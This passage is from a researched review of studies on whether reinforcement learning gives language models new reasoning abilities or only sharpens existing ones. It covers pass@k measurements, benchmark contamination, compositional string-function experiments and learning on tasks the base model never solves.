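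Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses explained the results. They removed the AIME24 problems that the model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 looked much the same. They also read the successful solutions to the hardest problems, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the RL model for 4 of 6.

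These numbers are small, and judging a solution is harder than it sounds. One AIME24 problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The paper prints a base-model solution to it as an example of correct reasoning. The final equation has the right form, but the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later treats 437 + 468 as 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, giving the correct answer, 73. The model evidently had a workable method, but a strict marker would reject the solution.

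*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoT-Pass@K, a stricter version of pass@k that counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct.

An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged each chain several times. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version trained by DAPO. The base model caught up as usual under ordinary pass@k, but the RL model kept a clear lead under the stricter measure on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024.

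On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base and RL-trained models differed little even under the stricter measure, because the base model soon found sound solutions to most problems. On Minerva, RL brought no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the training data, since DAPO's problems all had whole-number answers and Minerva has many physics questions. The stricter measure therefore changed the conclusion only on the hardest benchmarks, and it gives no reason to discount the base model's lead on Minerva.

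The judge makes mistakes, which could have biased the result in either direction. If it wrongly accepts 1% of flawed solutions, a model that reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning 100 times has a 63% chance of getting credit. That would help the base model at large K and narrow the measured gap. But if the judge was more likely to accept solutions in the tidier style of RL-trained models, that could have created part of the gap, and Wen and colleagues checked only some of its verdicts by hand.

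They also give a theoretical reason to expect better reasoning. Suppose a share c of the model's solutions reason correctly. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, and flawed reasoning with a lower probability β. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in large groups the average advantages under GRPO are

sound reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ
flawed reasoning: −c(α − β)/σ

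With c = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, these come to about 2.24 and −0.25, so training favors sound reasoning even though the reward checks only the answer. This is a good argument that RL improves the quality of reasoning, but it doesn't show that RL creates sound reasoning where there was none, because if c is zero for a problem, there is no sound solution to reinforce.

### When lost variety hides a gain

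Training may teach a model something useful and also make its attempts more alike, which is a subtler problem for pass@k. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base by RL and tested it on 120 AIME problems. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 10.0% to 19.3%, but the average number of different openings among 16 answers fell from 15.6 to 3.2.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two models. At each step, they compared the token each model ranked most probable given the solution so far. When the two tokens matched, the base model sampled the next token as usual. When they differed, the researchers used the RL model's token. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the RL model, but the combination recovered 90.5% of its gain in single-attempt accuracy. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL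 model alone.

Some of the gain clearly comes from unlocking abilities the base model already had. The RL model habitually opens with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word recovered 35% of the gain. Tokens borrowed from the RL model later in the response added another 5.2 points of accuracy. Inserting the base model's own most probable token at the same positions helped much less, as did inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules.

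The most natural explanation for the combination's lead is that RL improved some important decisions but made the model's attempts less varied, while the combination kept the better decisions and much of the base model's variety. This isn't proof of a new ability, because the base model may still have made the better decisions occasionally. But lost variety can hide what a model has learned, so an unchanged pass@k can't prove that training taught nothing, whichever tasks a study uses.

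### Longer training on more varied tasks

Yue and colleagues mostly tested models trained on one subject. Wen and colleagues report that ProRL's developers suggested such training runs stopped before the model had really begun to explore. This objection is partly about the choice of tasks, both for training and for testing.

ProRL starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It uses GRPO with DAPO's looser clipping and dynamic sampling, and adds a KL penalty for drifting from a reference model. ProRL periodically resets the reference model so that the penalty stops counting earlier drift and the trained model can keep changing.

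As described earlier, the first version of ProRL lost many more questions than it gained in Wu and colleagues' very large samples. The second version gained 48 and lost 175. Four of the paper's authors had also worked on ProRL, so the test is unlikely to be biased against it. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the first version scored 28% to the base model's 4% with one attempt, but 30% to the base model's 40% with 1,024. On two other puzzles, arc_1d and boxnet, it still led at the largest number of attempts shown.

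ProRL solved similar shares of the questions that the starting model had left unsolved in mathematics (6.6% of 136) and outside it (5.5% of 705). These newly solved questions make up 0.7% of ProRL's successes in mathematics and 3.6% outside it, which makes its gains look far more common outside mathematics. That difference comes almost entirely from the choice of questions, since the non-mathematical set included many more that the starting model had not solved.

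However, the second version no longer solved 4.4% of the mathematical questions that its starting model had solved, and 9.8% of the non-mathematical ones. Longer and more varied training therefore produced some lasting gains but did not prevent losses elsewhere.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared RL from different starting points. RL applied directly to a checkpoint from partway through pre-training raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When supervised fine-tuning came first, it produced a large gain in pass@32, which the subsequent RL slightly reduced. How much RL seems to add therefore depends on how much earlier training has already improved the model. However, 32 attempts per problem are too few to show that the early checkpoint couldn't already solve the problems that were solved only after RL.

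Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a newer result that agrees with Yue and colleagues. On a set of 30 mathematics problems, RL raised Qwen3-14B's single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Verma concludes that RL "sharpens" and "does not expand", and cancelled a longer run for that reason.

Pass@64 fell from 20 solved problems to 19. More importantly, the base model had left only ten problems unsolved. If RL could make 5.7% of unsolved problems solvable, the overall rate for ProRL's second version, a test with ten unsolved problems would still show no gain 56% of the time. Verma calls the result decisive only for the book's training set-up and says that a recipe like ProRL's remains untested there, but ten problems are too few to support a firm conclusion even for that set-up.

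### Benchmarks the model may have seen

If a base model's pre-training data included a benchmark's problems, the model may find the answers with enough attempts even if it can't work them out. RL would then seem to add nothing, because the base model's score is already near the top. This objection to the choice of tasks applies especially to Qwen models.

According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training the Qwen model with random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is right, still raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

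*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) replicated the contrast between Qwen and Llama on MATH-500 and attributed it to contamination, meaning that test problems had leaked into the training data. It also found that the base Qwen model did much worse with its official chat template, so its starting score was probably too low. This could account for much of the measured gain. In Liu and colleagues' tests, described earlier, dropping the same model's template raised its MATH-500 score by 18.4 points without any training.

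Another explanation is that clipping, the limit on how far each update can go, incidentally amplifies habits the model already favors, such as reasoning in computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead argues that clipping under random rewards mainly makes the model's outputs less varied, and that stronger models can benefit even without contamination. It notes that none of its training datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This is a fair defence of the training data, but it doesn't rule out that the model had seen MATH-500 elsewhere.

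*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that familiar questions aren't necessary. It trained models on strings of random tokens instead of questions and assigned rewards by coin toss. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper's explanation is that the instruction alone can prompt useful behavior, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

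Whichever explanation is right, a gain from random rewards must come from unlocking abilities the model already had, because the rewards contain nothing to learn from. This doesn't mean that gains from correct rewards on other tasks are also unlocking. *Checking the Checkers* reports that on a clean benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. Wen and colleagues also found that the RL model's lead was especially clear on AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen2.5-32B's training data ended.

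### Agents that search for information

Two studies from 2026 compared base and RL-trained models on document search instead of mathematics. In document search, a model learns new facts as it works. Both studies conclude that RL expanded what their models could do.

*KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) describes a search agent built on GLM 4.5 Air, which had already been through post-training. One of the agent's tasks is to answer biomedical questions by combining findings from a collection of nearly 27 million passages. After three rounds of RL, the trained model's best score in two attempts was higher than GLM 4.5 Air's best in sixteen. The trained model scored higher at every number of attempts tested.

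This result is impressive, but it isn't quite the opposite of Yue and colleagues' result. Answers on this task earn partial credit, so the figure is an average best score rather than the share of questions solved. It also covers only sixteen attempts, while their curves often crossed only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

A second result in *KARL* looks like more direct evidence of instilling. The developers trained a separate model on questions that required finding one person or thing from several clues, after removing every question that the model solved in all 16 attempts or in none. After training, the model solved 37.2% of the questions it had never solved before at least once in 16 attempts. Luck could explain much of this, because 16 failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a question. If two thirds of the "unsolved" questions had a true success rate of 5% per attempt,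 another 16 attempts would produce the same result without any training. A second set of attempts by the untrained model would show how much of the gain was luck.

The most informative experiment in *KARL* isolates the effect of training on summarization. When a search gets too long, the model has to compress its notes into a summary and continue from that. Accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.54 when the trained model wrote the summaries and the untrained model did everything else, and to 0.57 when the trained model did everything. Most of the gain therefore came from better summaries. The untrained model could already write summaries, so RL seems to have greatly improved an existing skill. Single-attempt accuracy can't show whether this made new questions solvable or only made success more frequent.

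*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses pass@(k, T), the chance of at least one success in k attempts when each attempt allows up to T rounds of searching. T matters because some questions need several searches in sequence. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first find out who the director is, so more attempts with a single search each won't help.

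They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 search questions, once with RL and once by imitation of expert solutions. Each model then had 64 attempts at 100 questions of each type, with up to five searches where searching was allowed:

| Test | Solved before RL | Solved after RL | Gained / lost | Solved after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 problems, no searching | 84 | 84 | 3 / 3 | 89 |
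| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 / 1 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 / 1 | 73 |

Zhai and colleagues used MATH-500 as a control because the training included no mathematics, so the unchanged score doesn't show what RL on mathematics would do. They emphasise the last row, where pass@(64, 5) rose from 0.77 to 0.81. The RL model was slightly worse than the original with one attempt and pulled ahead only as attempts increased, which is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found.

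The gain is four questions. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur 22% of the time. Pooling the two kinds of search question gives 10 to 2, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time, so the effect is probably real but small. This doesn't show that the newly solved questions were impossible before, because a question that a model fails 64 times could still have a success rate of 4.6%.

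According to Zhai and colleagues, RL produced the gain by reweighting strategies the model already had, so that it more often chose the ones that lead to correct answers. They disagree with Yue and colleagues mainly about what to call this. Zhai and colleagues call it teaching new capabilities, while Yue and colleagues treat reweighting as the alternative to teaching them.

Distillation widened coverage on mathematics benchmarks, but imitation reduced the number of dependent-search questions solved, and the imitating model tried far fewer combinations of searches. The mathematics result therefore doesn't establish a general rule that learning from examples widens coverage and RL doesn't.

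### Proofs of open problems

In his talk, Yue asked whether language models had reached their "AlphaGo moment", a reference to the Go program that discovered strategies no human had taught it. Frontier models have since proved famous open conjectures, so the answer now looks like yes for the finished systems. Nobody had found these proofs before, so they can't be memorised benchmark answers, and any that a computer has checked step by step can't be lucky guesses.

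We can't tell from a proof alone which stage of training made it possible, because pre-training, RL, tools and a very large number of attempts may all have contributed. Before crediting RL, a developer would have to give the pre-RL version of the model the same problem, tools and computing budget. If that version also found a proof, RL would not have been necessary. If it failed, that would be weaker evidence that RL was necessary, because the model might still have a small chance of success.

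## Experiments that control what the base model learned

Nobody can list everything a language model has learned from trillions of tokens of web text. If RL makes a model solve a new kind of problem, the method may already have been in that text. Some researchers avoid this doubt by controlling what a model learns before RL begins. In their experiments, RL can appear either to have taught a model something new or only to have unlocked abilities it already had, depending on which problems they test the same trained model on.

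Suppose researchers invent a function, name it func_16 and teach it to a model. The model could not have learned this function from the web, and the researchers know which combinations of functions it has never seen. They can also change one part of the earlier training and repeat the experiment, which would cost too much with a frontier model. But the control is complete only if they train the model from scratch. If they start from a released model, they know where it learned func_16, but not whether it could already combine functions in general.

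### Problems just out of reach

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues controlled all of the training data. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic problems. Each problem starts as a network of quantities that depend on one another, which a program turns into a story about a subject such as zoo animals or schools. The number of operations needed to solve a problem sets its difficulty. For example, if a zoo has 3 lions and twice as many elephants, finding the total number of animals takes two operations (3 + 2 × 3 = 9).

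The base model was trained only on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts, it could solve nearly all new problems in that range, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues applied RL to copies of this model, training each on 200,000 samples from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

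| Test problems | Base model, 128 attempts | Effect of RL on pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | Nearly all solved | No gain, whichever range RL used |
| 11–14 operations | Some solved | Gain when RL used 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 operations | Almost none solved | Gain when RL used 11–14 operations |

The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL extends what a model can do only if pre-training has left enough room for improvement and the RL problems are at the model's "edge of competence", meaning difficult but not yet out of reach.

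The first row of the table is weak evidence about RL because there is so little headroom, but it illustrates task selection bias well. One model had RL on problems with 11–14 operations. A researcher who tested it only on problems with 2–10 operations would find higher single-attempt accuracy and unchanged pass@128, and would conclude that RL merely sharpens existing abilities. Another who tested it on 15–20 operations would find that it solves problems the base model failed in all 128 attempts.

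Zhang and colleagues argue that this explains the disagreement in the wider debate. Researchers who found no gain in pass@k, such as Yue and colleagues, used mathematics and coding tasks that pre-training covers well, while those who found large gains used synthetic tasks that it hardly covers. This convincingly explains the results on mathematics benchmarks where base models solved almost everything. It explains less about the coding results, because the starting model failed more than half of one block of problems and still solved only one more after RL. Explaining that result would require showing that the RL training problems were too easy or too hard for the model, which experiments on synthetic arithmetic can't do.

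The experiment also separates the choice of training tasks from the choice of test tasks. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that a model fails on the first attempt but solves within several, and rechecking which problems qualify as the model improves. Such problems can be right for training, but testing only on them introduces bias. Here, RL rewarded occasional successes on problems with 11 to 14 operations, and what the model learned carried over to longer problems. The model may have been able to solve some of those longer problems before RL, since 128 failures can't rule out a low success rate.

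In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested how much a model must already know about a subject before RL can help with it. They pre-trained models on problems set in one kind of story, with 2 to 20 operations, and added a second kind of story only in two-operation problems. They then ran RL on both kinds equally, at every level of difficulty. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, the model's skill did not transfer to it. When it made up 1%, the model improved even on 20-operation problems of the second kind, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%.

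The early examples can be very simple, since the model had never seen a long problem of the second kind before RL. The 1% figure probably doesn't apply to large models. One percent of this model's data is about 100 million tokens, but 1% of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would be 59 billion. A large model surely needs far less than that to learn the basics of a subject.

### Invented string functions

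In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a released model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 25 functions with meaningless names that each change a string of letters. One function removes repeated neighboring letters, so "tiheass" becomes "tiheas". Another reverses the string. Applying the first and then the second gives "saehit". They call a problem with one function Level 1, a problem with two nested functions Level 2, and so on.

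In the first stage, Yuan and colleagues gave the model the definition of a function and had it write solutions to Level 1 problems. They kept correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of the resulting examples, so that it had to memorize what each function does. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers is called rejection fine-tuning.

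In the second stage, Yuan and colleagues kept the definitions hidden and ran RL on single functions, on pairs, or on a mixture of both. They split the functions into two sets, trained on compositions from one and tested on compositions from the other, so the model could not have memorized the test pairs. For comparison, they also tried rejection fine-tuning on the pairs.

| Training in the second stage | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
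|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on combinations of four from about 1% to 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), a later study that reuses 24 of these functions, likewise reports that RL after supervised training improved accuracy at several depths.

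Composition was a separate difficulty for the model trained on single functions. It applied one function correctly about 90% of the time. If it had handled composition perfectly, it would have solved about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the pairs, but it solved fewer than 25%.

Rejection fine-tuning on pairs is close to the control that Li and Liu recommend for testing whether RL does more than select answers the model could already give. Here it did far worse than RL. One reason may be that RL also trains on wrong answers, making them less likely. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, made a similar comparison in an artificial grammar, where they knew the whole pre-training distribution. Rejection fine-tuning explored plenty of solutions, but many were invalid shortcuts, while RL concentrated on valid steps that the model could reuse. Abdulsalam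 and colleagues attribute the difference to how selective the training was, not to how much the model explored.

### Had the model forgotten how to compose?

Yuan and colleagues used another model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, to sort the answers to Level 3 problems by type of error. Before RL on pairs, more than half of the answers ignored the composition entirely, for example by working out one function and stopping. More than a third were based on a misreading of how the functions were nested. After RL on pairs, no answers ignored the composition, 28% were correct, and most of the remaining errors came from misapplying a single function.

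Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence of a new skill, but the errors also suggest that RL may have partly restored an ability that the first stage had suppressed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had been trained on a great deal of computer code, where nested functions are common, so it could probably follow a nested call before the experiment began. The first stage then trained it on 116,000 examples that each needed exactly one function, which may have taught it to stop after one.

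The failure of rejection fine-tuning counts against this explanation, since a few thousand examples of nested functions should have been enough to break such a habit. A direct test would be to give the original Llama model the definitions of two or three functions and ask it to compose them. If the original model did well, the first stage probably damaged the model's ability to compose.

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether RL on a string task improves performance on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18. They taught some models the basics of both tasks, using two-number puzzles for Countdown, and then ran RL only on the string task. Accuracy on three-number puzzles was about 17% without RL, 20% after RL on single string functions, and 35% after RL that included pairs of functions. On four-number puzzles,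 accuracy was about 6% after RL that included pairs, and close to zero for the other models.

This result is surprising because the two tasks look so different, and it suggests that RL is unlikely to have taught only facts about particular string functions. But a model that had RL on string pairs without any Countdown training failed completely at Countdown. Yuan and colleagues say it lacked the basic skills. Yet the original Llama model could add and subtract, so the string training may have disrupted skills it already had. RL on pairs may also have improved Countdown scores partly by undoing a habit of stopping after one step.

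### The charge against earlier studies

Yuan and colleagues also compared the models' pass@k. On problems with one or two functions, the lead of the model trained by RL on the mixture shrank as the number of attempts grew, just as Yue and colleagues had found on public benchmarks. On harder problems the lead widened, and with five functions it grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Each level had 256 test problems, so 25 points is about 64 problems, far too many to be due to chance.

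Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that RL only reranks a model's existing answers. In a blog post on the same work, they write that the claim "only holds true on tasks where the base model already performs well". They call the mistake the "reranking illusion", and suggest that the average score on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems can hide a new skill.

The criticism of earlier studies has two parts. The first is that they tested on tasks the base model could already solve, and the string results clearly show how this can mislead. The second is that they also trained on such tasks, so RL put little pressure on the model to learn anything new. Yuan and colleagues support the second point by showing that RL on single functions left the model's pass@k much the same at almost every level. They haven't shown that better training problems would have changed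 the results on mathematics or code, and they call their explanation of those results a conjecture.

In other experiments too, training on separate skills rarely taught a model to combine them. For *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built mathematics problems from 40 templates and chose training problems difficult enough to leave room for improvement. In one test, a model practiced finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial, and then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. RL improved performance on harder versions of familiar problems but helped little with such combinations. It barely helped when the problem needed a different approach, such as counting all cases and subtracting the invalid ones. Yuan and colleagues reply that OMEGA's training gave the models no incentive to learn to combine skills.

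In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this reply more directly, using lists, search trees and other data structures. They trained one model on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another on sequences of insertions and deletions. Training on single operations barely improved performance on mixed sequences, while training on sequences improved performance on sequences and generally preserved or improved it on single operations. The result held for models from three families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

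### Two strategies or one

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reached a more skeptical conclusion about RL. Its problems use arithmetic modulo 11, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 10, so 7 + 10 = 6. Each problem also replaces the numbers with random symbols, which makes it harder for a model to rely on arithmetic it already knows.

There are two types of problem. In an evaluation problem, the model starts from a known number and carries out a list of steps. For example, starting from 2 and adding 3 gives 5, and multiplying by 4 gives 20, which is 9 modulo 11. In an inversion problem, the model is given the steps and the result, 9, and has to find the starting number. It can reason backward, by dividing 9 by 4 to get 5 and then subtracting 3, or forward, by writing the equation 4 × (x + 3) = 9 and solving it. Forward reasoning is the natural strategy for evaluation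 problems, and backward reasoning for inversion problems.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 worked examples with 2 to 5 steps. One version of the data used only forward reasoning, one only backward reasoning, and one chose between them at random for each problem. All three models scored about 80% on new problems of the same length. Each then had RL on problems with 6 to 9 steps. These are their single-attempt accuracies on such problems before and after RL:

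| Strategies taught | All problems | Evaluation | Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% → 58.3% | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 24.5% → 50.8% | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 47.0% → 95.7% | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

The model that knew both strategies learned to match each one to the right type of problem within about 40 training steps, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call strategy selection. It then got better at carrying them out, which they call strategy improvement. When they made 90% of the RL problems evaluation problems, about 90% of the model's answers used forward reasoning. The model was still choosing the right strategy for each type, but someone who saw only the increase in forward reasoning might think RL had simply amplified one habit.

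Improvement depended on the difficulty of the RL problems. RL on problems with 2 to 5 steps raised the two-strategy model's accuracy on longer problems only to 60.0% and lowered the accuracy of both one-strategy models.

The forward-only model's scores near 11% on inversion problems were little better than guessing, since a blind guess among the eleven possible answers is right 9.1% of the time. RL had plenty of rewards to learn from on these problems, but most of them may have been for lucky guesses.

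Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that RL in their experiments selected and improved existing strategies but didn't create new ones. They don't claim that RL can never create new strategies, and they cite ProRL as a case where it seems to have done so. Their experiments used one small model and ran for a few hundred to a thousand training steps, which isn't enough to settle the general question.

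### Where the two experiments differ

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested composition by chaining problems so that the answer to each became an input to the next. They ran RL on chains of three to five problems. RL improved accuracy substantially when the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two problems, but brought no improvement when it had included only single problems, even though the model had the separate skills. They note that this is "in tension" with Yuan and colleagues' results and suggest that some examples of composition may be essential before RL.

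The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Yuan and colleagues | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters |
| Examples before RL | About 116,000 | 2,048 |
| RL problems | 50,000 pairs | 1,024 chains of three to five parts |
| Answers per problem in RL | 16 | 8 |
| KL penalty (β) | None | 0.05 |

The KL penalty is unlikely to be the cause, because even a β of 0.05 allows very large gains.

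The length of the RL problems probably matters most. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their model already solved some of the time, so it could earn rewards for composing. They also filtered prompts as DAPO does, so every update came from a problem the model solved on some attempts but not all. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with longer chains, where a model without any practice in chaining would very rarely produce a sound solution. Their answers also came from a small set and were much easier to guess than strings, which may have made this worse by rewarding many lucky guesses alongside the few sound solutions.

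Qu supports this explanation with a smaller version of the string experiment. The models learned two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Every model could do each operation almost perfectly. The test problems needed two to four operations, including both kinds, and a reward required every intermediate step to be right. Before RL, some copies of each model also trained on 100 or 300 examples of mixed operations. These are the single-attempt accuracies before and after RL:

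| Model | No mixed examples | 100 mixed examples | 300 mixed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

Without mixed examples, the two Qwen models behaved like the model in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment, and Gemma behaved more like Yuan and colleagues' Llama. All three had failed all 64 attempts at each of 150 test problems. But Qu found that before RL, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts.

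If Gemma solved each of those six problems once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, 64 attempts at each of 150 test problems would still produce no successes 64% of the time, so the test could not distinguish a model that was about to learn composition from two that were not. Qu examined Gemma's attempts only after seeing the result, so the explanation needs a planned test, but it fits all three studies. RL taught composition when a model already composed correctly occasionally, and a few hundred examples were enough to make a model do so.

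This makes the disagreement much smaller than it looks. In both experiments, models that could sometimes compose two steps before RL could compose more steps after it. Yuan and colleagues call the result a new skill, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues call it an improvement to an existing strategy.

### What counts as new

Yuan and colleagues define new skills as strategies that solve previously unsolvable problems by combining existing abilities. Critics can fairly object that this makes recombination new by definition. But excluding recombination would be worse, because every mathematical proof combines known rules of inference, so no proof could ever show a new ability. Counting every recombination as new would also be odd, since a model would then gain a new skill each time it learned to add numbers one digit longer.

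Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, distinguish repeating a known procedure for longer from building a solution with a new structure. They criticize Yuan and colleagues for treating composition only as a longer chain. Their test of Qwen2.5 models on larger Countdown puzzles provides evidence mostly about length. After RL training on puzzles with three or four numbers, the models solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts.

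To test the effect of solution structure, Park and colleagues removed every training puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, along with all four-number versions of that form. The RL-trained model learned to use these forms anyway. The base model could also write them, but it very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. RL had taught the model when to use forms it could already write. Whether that counts as a new ability again depends on the definition, and Park and colleagues don't take a side.

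Some structures were also harder to learn than others of the same size. In four-number puzzles with division as the last operation, 88% of the smallest model's proposed solutions were right when the work was split evenly, as in (A + B)/(C + D), but only 61% were right when the difficult part came second, as in A/(B − C/D). The second structure requires the model to choose the division before it has worked out what to divide by. A study that tests only one of these structures could easily overstate or understate what RL can teach.

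All these experiments use small models and mostly artificial tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) uses larger models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and joins existing problems into longer ones. The largest model solved 78.4% of three-problem chains after RL on pairs, compared with 58.5% after RL on single problems. Training on composed problems therefore seems to help outside string puzzles, but the model could already solve more than half of these chains without it, so the gain doesn't show that the model learned to solve anything it couldn't solve before.

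Natural problems are also harder to divide into parts. Researchers know exactly which skills a string function problem requires, but a difficult proof may depend on a choice of approach that nobody would have listed as a separate skill. OMEGA found the least improvement on such problems. In the string experiments, supervised training taught the individual functions before RL began, and Yuan and colleagues leave open whether RL could have taught those as well.

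## Reinforcement learning on tasks the base model never solves

RL can take a model from no observed success on a task to almost perfect scores, in some experiments without showing it a solution. Researchers found this by training on the tasks that most studies leave out. But ordinary pass/fail rewards don't work on such tasks without help, and sometimes that help supplies the missing ability. These researchers also tend to choose tasks that the model has a fair chance of learning, so their results are weak evidence of how often RL teaches a model something new.

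In *What Broke & Why* (2026), Verma describes a model trained without help on a task where every attempt failed. The model had nothing to learn from, and the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. Researchers have tried to get past this by giving partial credit, using easier problems, and supplying solutions from a stronger model. With any of these remedies, the trained model has discovered something if it produced the first correct solution itself, but the ability may have come from outside if a stronger model produced it.

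### An invented programming language

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DELTA, a set of programming tasks that follows on from OMEGA. One part adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of colors, such as red-blue-red. The paper turns the game into a small text language in which a program is a list of nodes. A puller node removes the first color from the tape and sends the robot to a different node depending on that color. A painter node adds a color to the end of the tape. The program accepts a robot by sending it to the end node, and rejects it by sending it nowhere or into an endless loop.

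The original game's solutions existed only as images on old websites, the text language was new, and Sun and colleagues wrote their own puzzles, so the model can't have memorized any solutions. But it had surely seen the general idea, because these programs work much like finite-state machines, a standard topic in computer science.

The main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS, with 742 for training and 100 for testing. Each puzzle is to write a program that accepts any tape containing a given sequence, such as blue-red-red-red. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been post-trained, and the prompt explained the whole language, but the model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each. For one puzzle, that is consistent with a success rate of up to 2.3%, at 95% confidence. But the puzzles are all alike, and pooling the 12,800 failures across the test set would put the average success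 rate below about one in 4,300.

Pass/fail RL made no progress, as expected. But programming tasks have an advantage over most mathematics problems, because a program can pass some test cases and fail others. Sun and colleagues first rewarded the share of test cases passed, so that two wrong programs could earn different rewards for GRPO to compare. Progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. One likely reason is that partial credit is easy to earn without solving the puzzle. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes every test in which rejection is correct.

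Sun and colleagues switched back to pass/fail rewards, starting from the model that had trained for 100 steps on partial credit. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts. Even at one success in 10,000, a correct program would turn up about every 13 steps, and GRPO gives a rare success a large weight. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply, and the trained model eventually solved the whole test set. Anyone who had stopped at step 400, after more than 300,000 attempts, would have concluded that RL couldn't teach this task.

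Nobody gave the model a correct program for any of these puzzles. It could learn from the test cases only which wrong programs were better than others, so this is a clear case of discovery.

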